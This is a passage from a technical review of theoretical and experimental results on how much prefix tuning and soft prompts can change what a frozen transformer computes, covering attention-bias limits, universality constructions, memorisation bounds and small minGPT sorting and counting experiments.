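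This works because the prefix has rewritten one token's vector. The rewriting needs a frozen query matrix that distinguishes that token from the others, and rewriting many kinds of token in different ways will generally need more prefix vectors. Full fine-tuning can change $H_2$, which alters the matching rule for all tokens at once. The remaining difference from full fine-tuning is therefore in how much a prefix of a given length can do. The four-term expansion does not prove that there is a pattern in layer 2 that no prefix can produce.

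### What the two-layer model leaves out

Petrov and colleagues leave out residual connections, normalisation and MLPs to keep the algebra short. Restoring each one gives the prefix more ways to affect the next layer, even if all positions give the prefix the same share of attention.

In a real transformer, layer 2 receives the residual stream, which includes $x_i+t_i$ rather than $t_i$ alone. The prefix shrinks $t_i$ but leaves $x_i$ unchanged. The old score is now the sum of matches between the tokens' own vectors, matches between the attention outputs, and mixed matches between the two. The prefix scales these parts by different amounts. If the tokens' own vectors contribute $+1$ to the contrast between queries A and B, the attention outputs $-2$ and the mixed matches $0$, the total is $-1$. A prefix that takes half the attention everywhere cuts the $-2$ to $-0.5$, so the total becomes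 $+0.5$. This change of sign could not happen in the simplified model with equal shares.

Normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its length before attention uses it. The length of a shifted vector depends on the angle between the content and $\mu$, so even a constant shift causes normalisation to rescale different positions by different factors. The prefix term and the query term then vary from key to key and no longer cancel in the softmax. Normalisation can also undo the flattening if the shift cancels a large component that all positions share, because the vectors become shorter and dividing by their length enlarges the differences between them.

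MLPs contribute the most obvious nonlinearity. A frozen unit that computes $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$, where the features $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, responds only when both features are present. If the prefix adds 1 to the unit's input, the unit computes $\max(0,\,a+b)$ and responds to either feature. If the prefix subtracts 1, the unit never responds. The prefix therefore changes the unit's function of the content without changing its weights, and the next attention layer computes its queries and keys from the result. The prefix can select only among the functions that the frozen units compute when their inputs are shifted, but a large model has many units.

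### Prefix tuning as a network with few trainable parts

For deeper models, Petrov and colleagues give up on expanding the scores and describe the whole prefixed transformer as a neural network in which only the prefix vectors are trainable. With two input vectors and one prefix vector, and leaving out the factors of $\sqrt{k}$ and the causal mask, a head's output at the first input is

$$y_1=\frac{\exp(x_1^\top Hs)\,W_Vs+\exp(x_1^\top Hx_1)\,W_Vx_1+\exp(x_1^\top Hx_2)\,W_Vx_2}{C_1},$$

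where $C_1$ is the sum of the three exponentials. The trained vector $s$ meets the input only through the single number $x_1^\top Hs$, which sets the size of the left-hand term and also enters $C_1$. The match between $x_1$ and $x_2$ involves no trained quantity, so the authors treat it as a fixed feature extractor. They treat each frozen MLP as a fixed activation function that happens to take many inputs. An ordinary network also alternates linear and nonlinear steps, but it trains the linear ones. They conclude that the prefixed structure is "unlikely to learn efficiently".

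The restriction to a single number is less severe with a longer prefix, because each prefix vector gives every position one such number per head. With 128 prefix vectors in a layer of 32 heads, each position gets 4,096 numbers, which equals the width of LLaMA-7B's residual stream. The argument is stronger for the movement of information between positions, because only frozen heads carry content from one position to another.

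Depth also loosens that restriction. Above layer 1, the vector at "bank" may contain information about "river" or "loan" from elsewhere in the sentence, if a frozen head collected it. A prefix there can then have a different effect depending on which word appeared. It is still limited to the information the frozen heads have collected, though prefixes in lower layers can influence what they collect.

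### What is proved for deep models and what is only likely

Petrov and colleagues prove that no prefix works on some frozen models. If one of the linear layers in an MLP has a weight matrix of zeros, the MLP destroys all information about the input, and no prefix can restore it. This example assumes that all information passes through the MLPs. In a standard transformer, residual connections carry the input around the MLPs, so the zeros would have to be elsewhere to have this effect, for instance in the final matrix that turns vectors into token scores. Full fine-tuning could overwrite the zeros, which a prefix cannot change.

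Ordinary pretraining is unlikely to produce such weights, according to the same paper that presents them. The example rules out a general theorem that prefixes can approximate any function on any frozen transformer, but it implies nothing about a particular pretrained model. The universality proofs have the same weakness, because they show only that suitable frozen weights exist.

Another kind of proof concerns what a prompt can make a frozen model memorise. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a dataset for a single-layer transformer in which two examples share a token. The prompt's effect is limited by how the outputs for that token are correlated across the examples. This resembles the two-input example for a single head, where a prefix had to contribute the same vector to both inputs. The paper then extends its analysis to several layers, so the effect of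 depth can be studied with proofs, but each such result depends on assumptions about the frozen weights and the data.

The rest of the argument about deep models is a judgement about what is likely, which Petrov and colleagues softened in their 2024 revision, along with the abstract. In 2023, they wrote that the representational capacity of the prefixed network "is severely limited" and dismissed the question of universal approximation as having no practical relevance. In the 2024 version, they moved the network view to an appendix, wrote that the capacity "may be limited", and removed the dismissal. In the discussion, they still call a prompt "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, even when cross-layer effects are included, but the section they cite does not prove this.

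Their remaining evidence is an experiment in which a rank-one LoRA correction, applied only to the MLPs of a small model, learned a counting task that a prefix with the same number of parameters failed to learn. This result fits poorly with the explanation based on bilinear effects, because the LoRA correction left every query and key matrix frozen. Any new attention pattern it produced must have come from changed inputs to later layers, and a prefix has to use the same route. The task therefore did not require changing $H_2$. The prefix may have failed because it could not change how each position processes its own vector, or because training did not find a setting that works.

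*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* starts from a different theory and also leaves the general question open. It describes pretraining as fixing the rule by which a model updates its internal state after each token. Tuning the weights can change that rule, while a soft prompt can only choose the state from which the rule starts. The paper calls the limits of this kind of reprogramming "currently unclear".

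### Soft prompts placed after the input

All of this assumes that the trained vectors cannot attend to the content. A soft prompt placed after the input can, so its trained vector works as a trained query. In the two-input example that no prefix could reproduce, fine-tuning gave three tokens the weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A vector $s$ placed last computes its own query $W_Qs$. If the frozen $W_Q$ can produce a query that gives the three tokens attention in the ratio 1:3:6, the head's output matches the fine-tuned output on both inputs, apart from the attention that the new position gives to itself. A GPT-style model predicts the first token of its response from the last position, so the output is already where the model uses it. The one-layer theorem still holds, because it describes the attention of content positions and the trained position is not one of them.

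The exception covers a lot of ordinary prompting, such as when a user pastes in a document and then asks a question about it, which puts the text prompt after the content. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether vectors after the input are more expressive than vectors before it. Unlike a prefix, a prompt at the end cannot change how the model processes the document itself, because the causal mask prevents input positions from attending to anything that follows them.

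### Soft prompts in a bidirectional encoder

T5's encoder has no causal mask, so a soft prompt's positions can attend to the input even when the prompt comes first. The 2024 version of the paper by Petrov and colleagues specifies a decoder-only model, and a footnote adds that the causal mask does not affect the results. That is true of a prefix with trained vectors in every layer, but extending the results to soft prompts requires the mask. Without it, the prompt's activations depend on the input, so they cannot be recorded once and reused as a fixed prefix.

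In the encoder's first layer, the prompt positions start with the same vectors for every input, and the one-layer theorem applies to the content positions. Each prompt position also collects a mixture of the content, with weights that its trained query helps to set. In the second layer, the content positions can attend to the prompt and receive that mixture. The prompt's contribution then carries information about the input and is no longer just a bias in a fixed subspace. Training also helps determine the path this information takes between positions. For example, a prompt position could collect information from words that indicate money or rivers, and the position of "bank" could receive it one layer later, even if no frozen head moves it there directly.

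A prefix with trained vectors in every encoder layer cannot carry information from one layer to the next through the prefix positions, because each layer replaces the vectors there. So in T5's encoder, prefixes do not rank above soft prompts in expressivity, although they do in a GPT-style model.

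## Proofs about what some frozen model could do with the right prompt

Several theorems seem to contradict these limits, including two from the paper that derived the limits. In that 2023 paper, Petrov and colleagues also proved that there is a frozen transformer in which one trained vector, placed before the input, controls everything the model does. Later papers proved universal approximation for other frozen transformers. How much these theorems imply about a pretrained model depends on how the frozen models work and what resources they need.

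### One vector as a lookup table

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens always picks the highest-scoring next token. Prompting it with one ordinary token can produce at most $V$ different continuations, because that token determines everything after it. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which one trained vector can produce any of the $V^N$ sequences of $N$ tokens. The transformer has one attention layer with two heads, a three-layer MLP and embeddings of $N$ numbers. The trained vector's $j$th coordinate is $(Y_j-1)/V$, where $Y_j$ is the vocabulary index of the $j$th token in the desired sequence. If $V=3$, the vector for the sequence 2, 3, 1 is $(1/3,\,2/3,\,0)$.

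In a companion theorem, the user types one token and the model replies with one token, so a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^V$ possible maps from input to reply. A single ordinary prompt token can select at most $V$ of these maps. A trained vector with $V$ coordinates can select any of them by storing, in each coordinate $v$, the index of the desired reply to token $v$, divided by $V$.

With three tokens, there are 27 possible maps from the user's token to the reply. Suppose we want the model to answer 1 with 3, 2 with 1, and 3 with 3. The trained vector is $(1,\,1/3,\,1)$, and a small frozen network can use it as a lookup table. When the user types token 2, one head attends only to the prompt position and copies $(1,\,1/3,\,1)$. The other head attends to the user's token and copies its code, $(0,1,0)$. The MLP adds the two vectors, subtracts 1 from each coordinate and sets negative results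 to zero, which leaves $(0,\,1/3,\,0)$. Adding the coordinates and multiplying by 3 gives 1, so the model outputs token 1. To change a reply, we change the corresponding coordinate of the trained vector.

The one-layer theorem holds for this network. The prompt adds the same bias whichever token the user types, and the frozen MLP uses that token to select one coordinate of the bias and discard the others, so the reply still depends on the input. The prompt therefore supplies the contents of a lookup table that the frozen weights can already read.

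For LLaMA-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the construction would require a vector with 32,000 coordinates, whereas the model's real embeddings have 4,096. Each coordinate would need about 15 bits to distinguish 32,000 replies. The total of about 480,000 bits is the size of the table written out in full, so the construction doesn't compress the table. Longer replies need a longer soft prompt, and longer inputs need a deeper model.

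### Numbering every possible function

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* extends this idea to continuous functions of whole sequences. Each input and output is a sequence of $n_X$ vectors with $d$ coordinates between 0 and 1. The target functions are Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most $C$ times that distance. The paper proves that for every error $\varepsilon$, there is a single transformer that can approximate any of these functions to within $\varepsilon$ when given the right prompt for that function. This transformer has two heads per attention layer and MLPs only four neurons wide. The error is an average over all inputs, so the prompted model may still be badly wrong on a small set of them.

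The proof rounds every coordinate to a grid with spacing $\delta$. This leaves $G=\delta^{-dn_X}$ possible inputs and $G^G$ functions from the grid to itself. Each function gets its own prompt, which serves as its index. The frozen transformer takes a prompt and an input, and returns the value of the prompt's function at that input.

The original construction needs many attention layers, and the number grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, achieve the same with one attention layer and one head. They state the prompt length explicitly:

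$$n_S\ \ge\ n_X\left(\frac{2C\,(dn_X)^{1/\alpha}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dn_X},$$

where $\alpha$ is the exponent in the error measure ($\alpha=2$ for a root-mean-square error). The large power is just $G$, the number of grid inputs, so the prompt has $n_XG$ vectors. A table that listed the output sequence for every grid input would have exactly the same number. Counting explains the match. Prompts on the same grid come in $G^{\,n_S/n_X}$ varieties, and numbering $G^G$ functions with them requires $n_S\ge n_XG$. A prompt that can select any possible table is therefore as long as the table.

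For a function of two tokens with two coordinates each, where $C=1$, $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.4$, the formula gives 20,000 prompt vectors. Halving the error multiplies that number by 16. The MLPs are even larger, because the construction needs either two MLP layers with a number of neurons that grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^{d(n_S+n_X)}$, or about that many layers of width four. The exponent in this example is 40,004.

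At realistic widths, the theorem requires sizes far too large to build. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2025) applies it to two input-output pairs of two tokens each, at the width of BERT-base (768), allowing an error as large as a typical embedding. The paper reports that this would require more than $10^{10^{640}}$ "neurons". That figure seems to describe the MLP, since the formula for the prompt alone gives about $10^{641}$ vectors, still far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

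Hu and colleagues prove only that their prompt length is enough for their construction. They call this length a "lower bound" on the number of vectors required, but a different frozen model might need a much shorter prompt.

### Storing a function as examples

A less wasteful construction puts samples of the function into the prefix and lets attention interpolate between them. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function of one token this way, if the token's vector has length one and so lies on a sphere. This condition is reasonable because the normalisation in real transformers also puts vectors on a sphere.

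Each prefix vector stores a point $a_m$ on the sphere and the target function's value there, $f(a_m)$. The frozen head compares the input $x$ with every stored point and averages the stored values:

$$h(x)=\frac{\sum_m \exp(\kappa\,x^\top a_m)\,f(a_m)}{\sum_m \exp(\kappa\,x^\top a_m)} .$$

The constant $\kappa$ controls how strongly the head's attention concentrates on nearby points. Suppose the prefix stores the value 5 at $(1,0)$ and the value 1 at $(0,1)$, with $\kappa=10$. For the input $(0.8,\,0.6)$ the scores are 8 and 6, so the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12 and the output is about 4.5. Storing more points and raising $\kappa$ makes the approximation more accurate.

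The construction needs specially chosen frozen weights. The head's vectors are divided into three equal blocks for the input, the stored points and the stored values. The query-key matrix compares the input block with the point block, and the value matrix reads only the value block. The query-key matrix also contains a large negative constant to stop content tokens from attending to themselves or each other. As printed, this works for a single input token but can fail for several, because the constant multiplies the dot product of two content vectors, and the result is large and positive when they point in opposing directions. This would be fixed if every content vector had an extra coordinate equal to 1 and the penalty were based on that coordinate.

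On a sphere of dimension $q\ge 8$, the prefix length proven sufficient for error $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon^{-(10+14q+4q^2)}$. At $q=8$ the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about $10^{114}$. This upper bound may be far from tight, and smoother functions need fewer vectors. When training changes the transformer's weights instead, Petrov and colleagues cite growth of about $\varepsilon^{-q}$ in the number of trained parameters. They leave open whether prefixes are inherently less efficient or their proof is loose.

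Petrov and colleagues use $n_X+2$ attention layers for functions of a whole sequence of $n_X$ tokens, however small the allowed error. Two layers pack the sequence into one number, whose digits encode all the coordinates. Each remaining layer unpacks that number and computes the output for one position. A soft prompt could imitate the prefix with about $n_X$ times as many vectors, given suitable attention weights and position encodings. Petrov and colleagues consider it "highly unlikely" that pretraining on real data would produce such a model.

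The one-token result is more plausible, and *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* shows that it does not require designed weights. The network in that paper has one layer and one head, with random Gaussian weights that are never trained. For almost every draw of the weights and any reasonably smooth function of one input token, some soft prompt makes the network approximate that function.

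The prompt again stores $n$ sample points and their values, but it has to work with the network's existing matrices. For each sample point, the proof solves a system of linear equations for a vector that gives the desired attention score with every possible input and carries the right value. Raising all the prompt's scores by the same amount then makes the input's attention to itself negligible. The equations have a solution if the weights meet a mild rank condition, which Gaussian weights do with probability one.

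The error bound falls roughly as $n^{-2a/(2a+D)}$, where $n$ is the number of vectors, $a$ (at most 1) measures the function's smoothness, and $D$ is the dimension of the surface on which the inputs lie. With $a=1$, halving the bound takes about 4 times as many vectors when $D=2$ and about 2,000 times as many when $D=20$. The vectors also have to get longer, and with fixed embeddings their length grows at most as $n^{2/(2a+D)}$, which is $\sqrt n$ when $a=1$ and $D=2$. Petrov and colleagues suggest that a similar effect in their construction explains why trained prefix vectors tend to be longer than token embeddings.

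These results fit the one-head formula, in which the prefix's contribution $\Delta_i$ depends only on the query at position $i$. With enough prefix vectors, $\Delta_i can be almost any function of that query. This is sufficient for the random network because its input is a single token.

In a deep pretrained model, a long prefix could in principle compute something new from information the frozen heads have already moved to a position, but the size of each head's query limits what the prefix can use. In LLaMA-7B, each head reduces a vector of 4,096 numbers to a query of 128, and the prefix's effect through that head can depend only on what those 128 numbers preserve.

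### The prompt as a program

A prompt can also serve as instructions for a frozen model. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* builds transformers that read the description of a small neural network from the prompt and run that network on the input. The version that needs only a fixed number of prompt tokens has eight layers and at most eight heads. More complicated functions take more bits to describe, so a fixed number of tokens can reach any accuracy only if the numbers in them have unlimited precision.

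*Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proves the broadest result of this kind, that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. An ordinary computer has the same property, since its circuits stay fixed while users load different programs. But most fixed circuits can't be programmed this way, and the theorem does not show that any particular language model can.

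### Datasets that no prompt can make a shallow model memorise

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* also proves limits for a single-layer transformer whose weights need not have been chosen to make prompting work. No prompt, however long, can make this model memorise the paper's datasets of examples that share a token. The paper explains this failure with a geometric argument.

When two inputs end in the same token, the prompt contributes the same vector $b$ to both outputs of a single head, as in the earlier two-input example. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be the outputs without a prompt, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the outputs we want. Each prompted output is a weighted average of the old output and $b$. To get $u_1$, $b$ must lie on the line from $t_1$ through $u_1$, beyond $u_1$. To get $u_2$, it must also lie on the line from $t_2$ through $u_2$. Two such lines often cross in a plane, but in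 three or more dimensions they usually do not.

For example, let $t_1=(0,0,0)$ and $u_1=(1,0,0)$, which puts $b$ on the first axis, where the third coordinate is always 0. If $t_2=(0,0,1)$ and $u_2=(0,1,1)$, then the third coordinate of $b$ must be 1. No vector satisfies both conditions, so no prompt produces both outputs.

A prompt could still produce the right answers if the MLP after the attention layer mapped many different attention outputs to the same answer. The theorem therefore assumes that the MLP can do this only to a limited extent, and that the query, key and value matrices have full rank. Hu and colleagues cite these assumptions to explain why they reached the opposite result. Their frozen model has an enormous MLP that can map every attention output to whatever answer the dataset requires.

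*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* proves that, without the shared token, a prompt for a single-layer transformer needs a number of trained parameters at least proportional to $n$ to memorise $n$ examples. For LoRA, a number proportional to $n$ is enough. Both bounds are linear in $n$, so the result does not rule out a prompt that needs about as many parameters as LoRA.

For models with several layers, the same paper gives conditions under which the prompted transformer is invertible, so it maps different inputs to different outputs. Under those conditions, no prompt can make it memorise two examples that have exactly the same output vector. Classification doesn't usually require identical output vectors, because two inputs get the same label as long as the same token scores highest for both.

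### How many arbitrary facts a prompt can hold

Meyer and colleagues drop the assumptions about weights and study any given transformer of any depth, with or without a causal mask, though they limit the norm of the vectors. They show that the number of arbitrary input-output pairs a soft prompt can make the model reproduce grows at most in proportion to $n_S/n_X$, the prompt length divided by the length of one input.

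A rough count shows why a prompt's length limits how many inputs it can map to arbitrary outputs. A transformer with bounded inputs is Lipschitz, so small changes to the prompt cause only small changes in the output. At a given error tolerance, a prompt of $n_S$ vectors therefore has at most about $B^{n_S}$ distinguishable effects, where $B$ depends on the model. There are about $D^{kn_X}$ distinguishable ways to assign outputs to $k$ inputs, for some number $D$. Prompts can produce every assignment only if $B^{n_S}$ is at least $D^{kn_X}$, so $k$ can be at most a constant times $n_S/n_X$.

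They also prove a limit that holds for prompts of any length. Softmax attention takes a weighted average, so a very long prompt affects it through the proportions of different vectors in the prompt. Once the prompt has many vectors of every useful kind, adding more changes those proportions too little to matter. Beyond some number of pairs $K$, the share of possible answers that any prompt can produce shrinks exponentially.

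Meyer and colleagues present this as a formal proof that performance degrades with long contexts. A ceiling is a weaker result than degradation, because performance could also rise and then level off below it. The ceiling may also be very high. It depends on how strongly the model can amplify small changes, and the available bound for a single head contains the factor $\exp(2\lVert W_K^\top W_Q\rVert r^2)$, where $r$ is the maximum vector length and the norm measures how much the combined matrix can stretch a vector. If $\lVert W_K^\top W_Q\rVert r^2$ is 20, this factor is about $2\times10^{17}$ for one layer.

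The bound also concerns arbitrary answers, which the model has to store one by one. A task that follows a rule may need far less capacity. Full fine-tuning also has finite capacity, because a model has finitely many weights of limited precision, but it can adjust many more numbers.

*Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* (2025) proves that a transformer of constant size can memorise $n$ pairs with a prompt of about $\sqrt{nN}$ vectors, up to logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the sequence length. For 10,000 pairs of 100 tokens, that is about 1,000 vectors, whereas a prompt that listed the pairs would need about a million. Storing even one arbitrary yes-or-no answer per pair takes $n$ bits, so each prompt vector has to carry more bits as $n$ grows. That is impossible under a fixed limit on vector length and a fixed error tolerance, which Meyer and colleagues' theorem assumes. The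 apparent conflict with the linear limit must therefore come from the two papers placing different limits on the size and precision of their prompts.

### Why text prompts have tighter limits

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study hard prompts, which are made of ordinary tokens. They prove that, for some sets of questions, no frozen transformer can be steered to every possible set of answers by hard prompts whose length grows only as a fixed polynomial in the length of the longest answer. They contrast this with Hu and colleagues' theorem that soft prompts can memorise any finite dataset.

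The contrast comes largely from different rules for the two kinds of prompt. Yu and colleagues' length limit depends on the longest answer, not the number of questions, so a task with enough questions has more possible answer sets than there are permitted prompts. Hu and colleagues allow prompts of exponential length. On a real computer, a soft prompt also can take only finitely many values. One vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds at most 65,536 bits, compared with about 15 bits for one token from a vocabulary of 32,000. A soft prompt can therefore hold up to about 4,400 times as much information as a text prompt of the same length, but a task with enough questions would still exceed its capacity.

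Yu and colleagues also find that prompts can be too short or too long. If a transformer cannot solve a long task without a prompt, then with high probability a prompt much shorter than the task won't help. If the prompt is much longer than the task, then with high probability the model gives the same answer to all questions that have the same length and the same last token. The attention formula suggests that this happens because a very long prompt can take nearly all the attention, so the rest of the question contributes almost nothing and the answer depends on the last token and its position. Prompts whose length is proportional to the task's length avoid both problems, and for certain transformers and tasks they improve performance with high probability.

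Even when a good text prompt exists, finding it may be infeasible. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any prompt of permitted length reaches a given loss is NP-complete, even for a task with one question. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case. The proof does not apply to soft prompts, which gradient descent can adjust continuously.

### Some frozen model and this frozen model

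The universality theorems differ mainly in the frozen model they assume.

| Result | Frozen model | What a prompt can make it compute | Prompt length in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues, 2023 | One designed attention layer and an MLP | Any map from one token to one token | 1 vector with $V$ coordinates |
| *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* | Deep designed model that numbers all functions on a grid | Any Lipschitz function of a sequence | Long enough to number every function |
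| Hu and colleagues | One designed attention layer with enormous MLPs | Any Lipschitz function of a sequence | Grows as $\varepsilon^{-dn_X}$ |
| Petrov and colleagues, 2024 | One designed head | Any continuous function of one token | Grows as $\varepsilon^{-(10+14q+4q^2)}$ |
| *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* | Almost any random one-layer network | Any reasonably smooth function of one token | Error bound falls as $n^{-2a/(2a+D)}$ |

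The theorems about designed models have the same logical form. Write $g_\theta(P,\cdot)$ for the function that a model with frozen weights $\theta$ computes after prompt $P$. For a given error $\varepsilon$, the theorems state that

$$\text{there is a }\theta\text{ such that for every }f\text{ there is a }P\text{ with error}\left(g_\theta(P,\cdot),f\right)\le\varepsilon .$$

The mathematician chooses $\theta$ first, with every possible prompt in mind. An engineer who downloads a pretrained model has to work with the $\theta$ it comes with, and would need a guarantee that for every $f$ some prompt works with that particular $\theta$. The theorem does not imply this, because it only shows that some suitable $\theta$ exists.

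The limit theorems instead state that for any $\theta$ that meets certain conditions, there is some $f$ or some dataset for which every prompt fails. Both kinds of theorem can be true because they describe different frozen models. The earlier example of a model whose MLP weights are zero also shows this.

The random-network theorem comes closer to what the engineer needs, because it covers almost every $\theta$ of its type and anyone can check the rank condition for given weights. But it applies only to networks with one layer and one input token, so it leaves out the interaction between content tokens, which is the central issue in the dispute about prefixes.

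These proofs also affect the claim that prompts can elicit skills but cannot teach them. A model that stores every grid function in its weights seems only to retrieve the one that the prompt selects, which looks like eliciting. Supplying a prefix to a head that interpolates between stored examples looks more like teaching, because the head contains no information about the function beforehand. In both cases, the prompt needs enough bits to specify the function. The attention architecture therefore does not prevent a prompt from supplying a function that the weights do not favour over any other. If pretrained models can't be taught this way, the reason must be their particular weights, the length and precision of practical prompts, or training.

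In their 2024 paper, Petrov and colleagues moved towards a narrower claim, suggesting that prefixes change how a model processes each token, much as fine-tuning only the MLPs would, while the pretrained attention patterns continue to move information between tokens. If so, a prefix can teach a new task as long as the task needs no new attention pattern. They also suggest that developers could build this ability in by giving every layer one head with the designed structure. It is still unknown which functions a real pretrained transformer can approximate with a prefix, and they expect this to be considerably harder to answer than whether a suitable model exists.

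## Controlled experiments on small transformers with known skills

Petrov and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether a prefix can teach a model new skills or only elicit those it already has. They used minGPT, a minimal implementation of a GPT-style model, to train small transformers from scratch on short lists of tasks involving sequences of digits. They averaged results over ten random seeds in the first two experiments and over three in the third.

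| Pretraining | Target task | Prefix vectors per layer | Accuracy before tuning | Accuracy with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort | Descending sort | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Four mixed tasks | Ascending sort | 1 | 25% | 95% |
| Four mixed tasks | Descending sort | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| Four mixed tasks | Add 1 to each digit | 1 | 24% | 95% |
| Four mixed tasks | Add 2 to each digit | 1 | 22% | 98% |
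| Four mixed tasks, deeper model | Ascending sort, then add 1 | 12 | 0% | 93% |
| Four mixed tasks, deeper model | Double histogram | 12 | 0% | 1% |

### Reversing a learned sorting order

The model in the sorting experiment had one layer with one attention head. It learned to sort ten random digits from 0 to 7 in ascending order and got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning on descending order reached 85% accuracy, while a one-vector prefix stayed at 0%. Full fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on ascending order to 0%. The prefixed model couldn't sort in ascending order either, but removing the prefix restores the original model.

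The attention plots are consistent with the one-layer theorem. When the pretrained model generated the first digit of its response, its head attended mostly to the smallest digits in the input. Full fine-tuning reversed this pattern, but the prefix did not change the relative attention over the input. For the input 2 6 0 1 4 6 3 0 1 2, the fine-tuned model's response began 6 6 4 3, and the prefixed model's began 0 0 0 1 3.

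The one-layer formula comes close to proving that every possible prefix would fail on this model, though Petrov and colleagues do not give a proof. Suppose the head's attention weight falls by a factor of ten for each step up in digit, so that a 7 gets a ten-millionth of the weight of a 0. Take two inputs that each contain a 0 and differ in only one place, where one has a 7 and the other a 6, each the largest digit in its input. If both inputs end in the same digit, the query at the last position is the same, and so is the prefix's contribution $\Delta_i$. The head's outputs then differ by about a millionth, and the frozen MLP would have to turn that difference into a different first digit.

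Under this assumption, a prefixed model can only guess the largest digit. Its best strategy is to always guess 7, which is right about 74% of the time because that is how often ten random digits include a 7. No prefix of any length could then match the 85% accuracy of full fine-tuning. This argument depends on the head's attention being sharp. If the weight only halved from each digit to the next, a 7 would keep 1/128 of the weight of a 0, and the MLP might be able to use it.

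Even with sharp attention, this doesn't explain why the score was 0% and not, say, 20%. Part of the reason may be that the scoring counts only fully correct sequences. A model that got each digit right half the time, independently, would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. The prefix could therefore have learned something about descending order without raising the reported score.

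### Selecting one of four learned tasks

The second model had one layer with four heads. Each training example paired an input with one of four responses: the digits in ascending order, the digits in descending order, each digit plus one, or each digit plus two. All four were equally common, and nothing in the input indicated which one would follow, so the pretrained model scored about 25% on each task. With a one-vector prefix trained for one task, it scored at least 90% on that task and almost nothing on the other three.

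One of the four heads attended to large digits first, another to small digits first, and the other two went through the input in order. The model therefore already had the attention patterns for all four tasks, and the prefix only had to select which task to perform.

Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention heads compute all four answers in parallel and write them to different subspaces of the residual stream. On this account, the MLP then selects one answer based on a signal in another part of the stream, and the prefix selects the task by setting that signal through its bias.

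In a small version with two tasks, suppose the ascending answer for some input starts with 2 and the descending answer starts with 6. One frozen MLP unit promotes 2 with strength $\max(0,\,a+s-1)$, and another promotes 6 with strength $\max(0,\,b+u-1)$. Here $a=b=1$ because both answers are present in the stream, and $s$ and $u$ are the selection signals. Without a prefix, $s=u=0.5$, so 2 and 6 tie at strength 0.5. A bias that adds 0.5 to $s$ and subtracts 0.5 from $u$ raises the strength for 2 to 1 and lowers the strength for 6 to 0. The same bias works for every input, because the input determines the answers and the bias only affects the choice between them.

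The evidence for this mechanism in the trained model is a plot of two randomly chosen dimensions of the attention layer's output. Petrov and colleagues recorded this output for ten inputs at the last input position, where the task must be determined. Without a prefix, the points were unrelated to the response that followed, but with the four prefixes they formed four clusters.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because adding four sufficiently different biases to the same ten points will produce four clusters whether or not the MLP uses those dimensions to select a task. The prefix could also select the task through attention. The share of attention the prefix receives can differ between heads, so a prefix could take most of the attention in three heads and little in the fourth, leaving the fourth head's answer dominant. Adding the bias directly to the attention layer's output, without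 a prefix, would show whether the bias alone is enough. The 2023 version of the paper stated that the plot "shows" the bias acting as a task selector, while the published version says that the bias may act as one.

The experiment is still a useful control for the others. Gradient descent reliably found a working prefix when the model had the skill, so a basic fault in the training procedure is unlikely to explain the 0% on descending order. But a working prefix was easy to find here, because choosing one of four tasks takes only two bits of information. The model needs them mainly to produce the first digit of the response, which usually reveals the task and lets the model continue from there.

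### Combining learned skills, and learning to count

In the third experiment, Petrov and colleagues pretrained a deeper model on the same four tasks, then trained prefixes for two tasks that were not in the pretraining data. The first task was to sort the digits in ascending order and add one to each. The second, which they call the double histogram, was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. Despite the name, this takes only one round of counting. Prefix tuning reached 93% accuracy on the first task and 1% on the second.

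They conclude that a prefix can make a model combine skills it has but may not be able to give it one it lacks. "Elicit" is a loose description of the 93% result, since the pretrained model scored 0% on the combined task and its training included no examples of it. The frozen weights contained the two separate steps, and the prefix had to get the model to apply one to the result of the other, perhaps by selecting sorting in the lower layers and adding in the higher ones.

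The counting result is hard to interpret. According to Petrov and colleagues, the task needs skills that pretraining did not provide, namely finding other instances of the same token and counting them. But sorting with repeated digits needs something similar. To write 0, 0, 1 and not 0, 1, a model must track whether it has written as many zeros as the input contains. The pretrained model sorted well, so it probably had some way of comparing counts. Prefix tuning may have failed because no prefix could direct that ability to the output, rather than because the model lacked it. The list of training tasks therefore may not fully identify the skills the model learned.

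The experiment also tests only one combination of skills and one supposedly new skill, on a model that knows four operations on digits. Four skills give at most 16 ordered pairs, and some of those are redundant, such as sorting a sequence twice. A thousand skills would give a million pairs, and longer chains would give many more. A task that counts as new for the toy model might therefore be an ordinary combination for a large one. In 2023, Petrov and colleagues wrote that prompts and prefixes "cannot steer the model towards new adversarial behaviors", which they softened to "might be unable" to in the published version. The experiment gives little support for either claim.

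The same caution applies to their proposal to use prefix tuning as a diagnostic. They write that if training a prefix for a task fails, the model probably lacks one of the necessary skills. That inference would hold only if training always found a prefix when one existed, and if every skill in the weights could be elicited by a prefix.

### LoRA and a prefix with the same number of parameters

The number of trained parameters doesn't explain why the prefix failed at counting where LoRA succeeded. In the matched LoRA test mentioned earlier, rank-one corrections to the MLPs reached 92% on the double histogram, while a prefix of 12 vectors per layer, with the same number of trained parameters, reached 0%.

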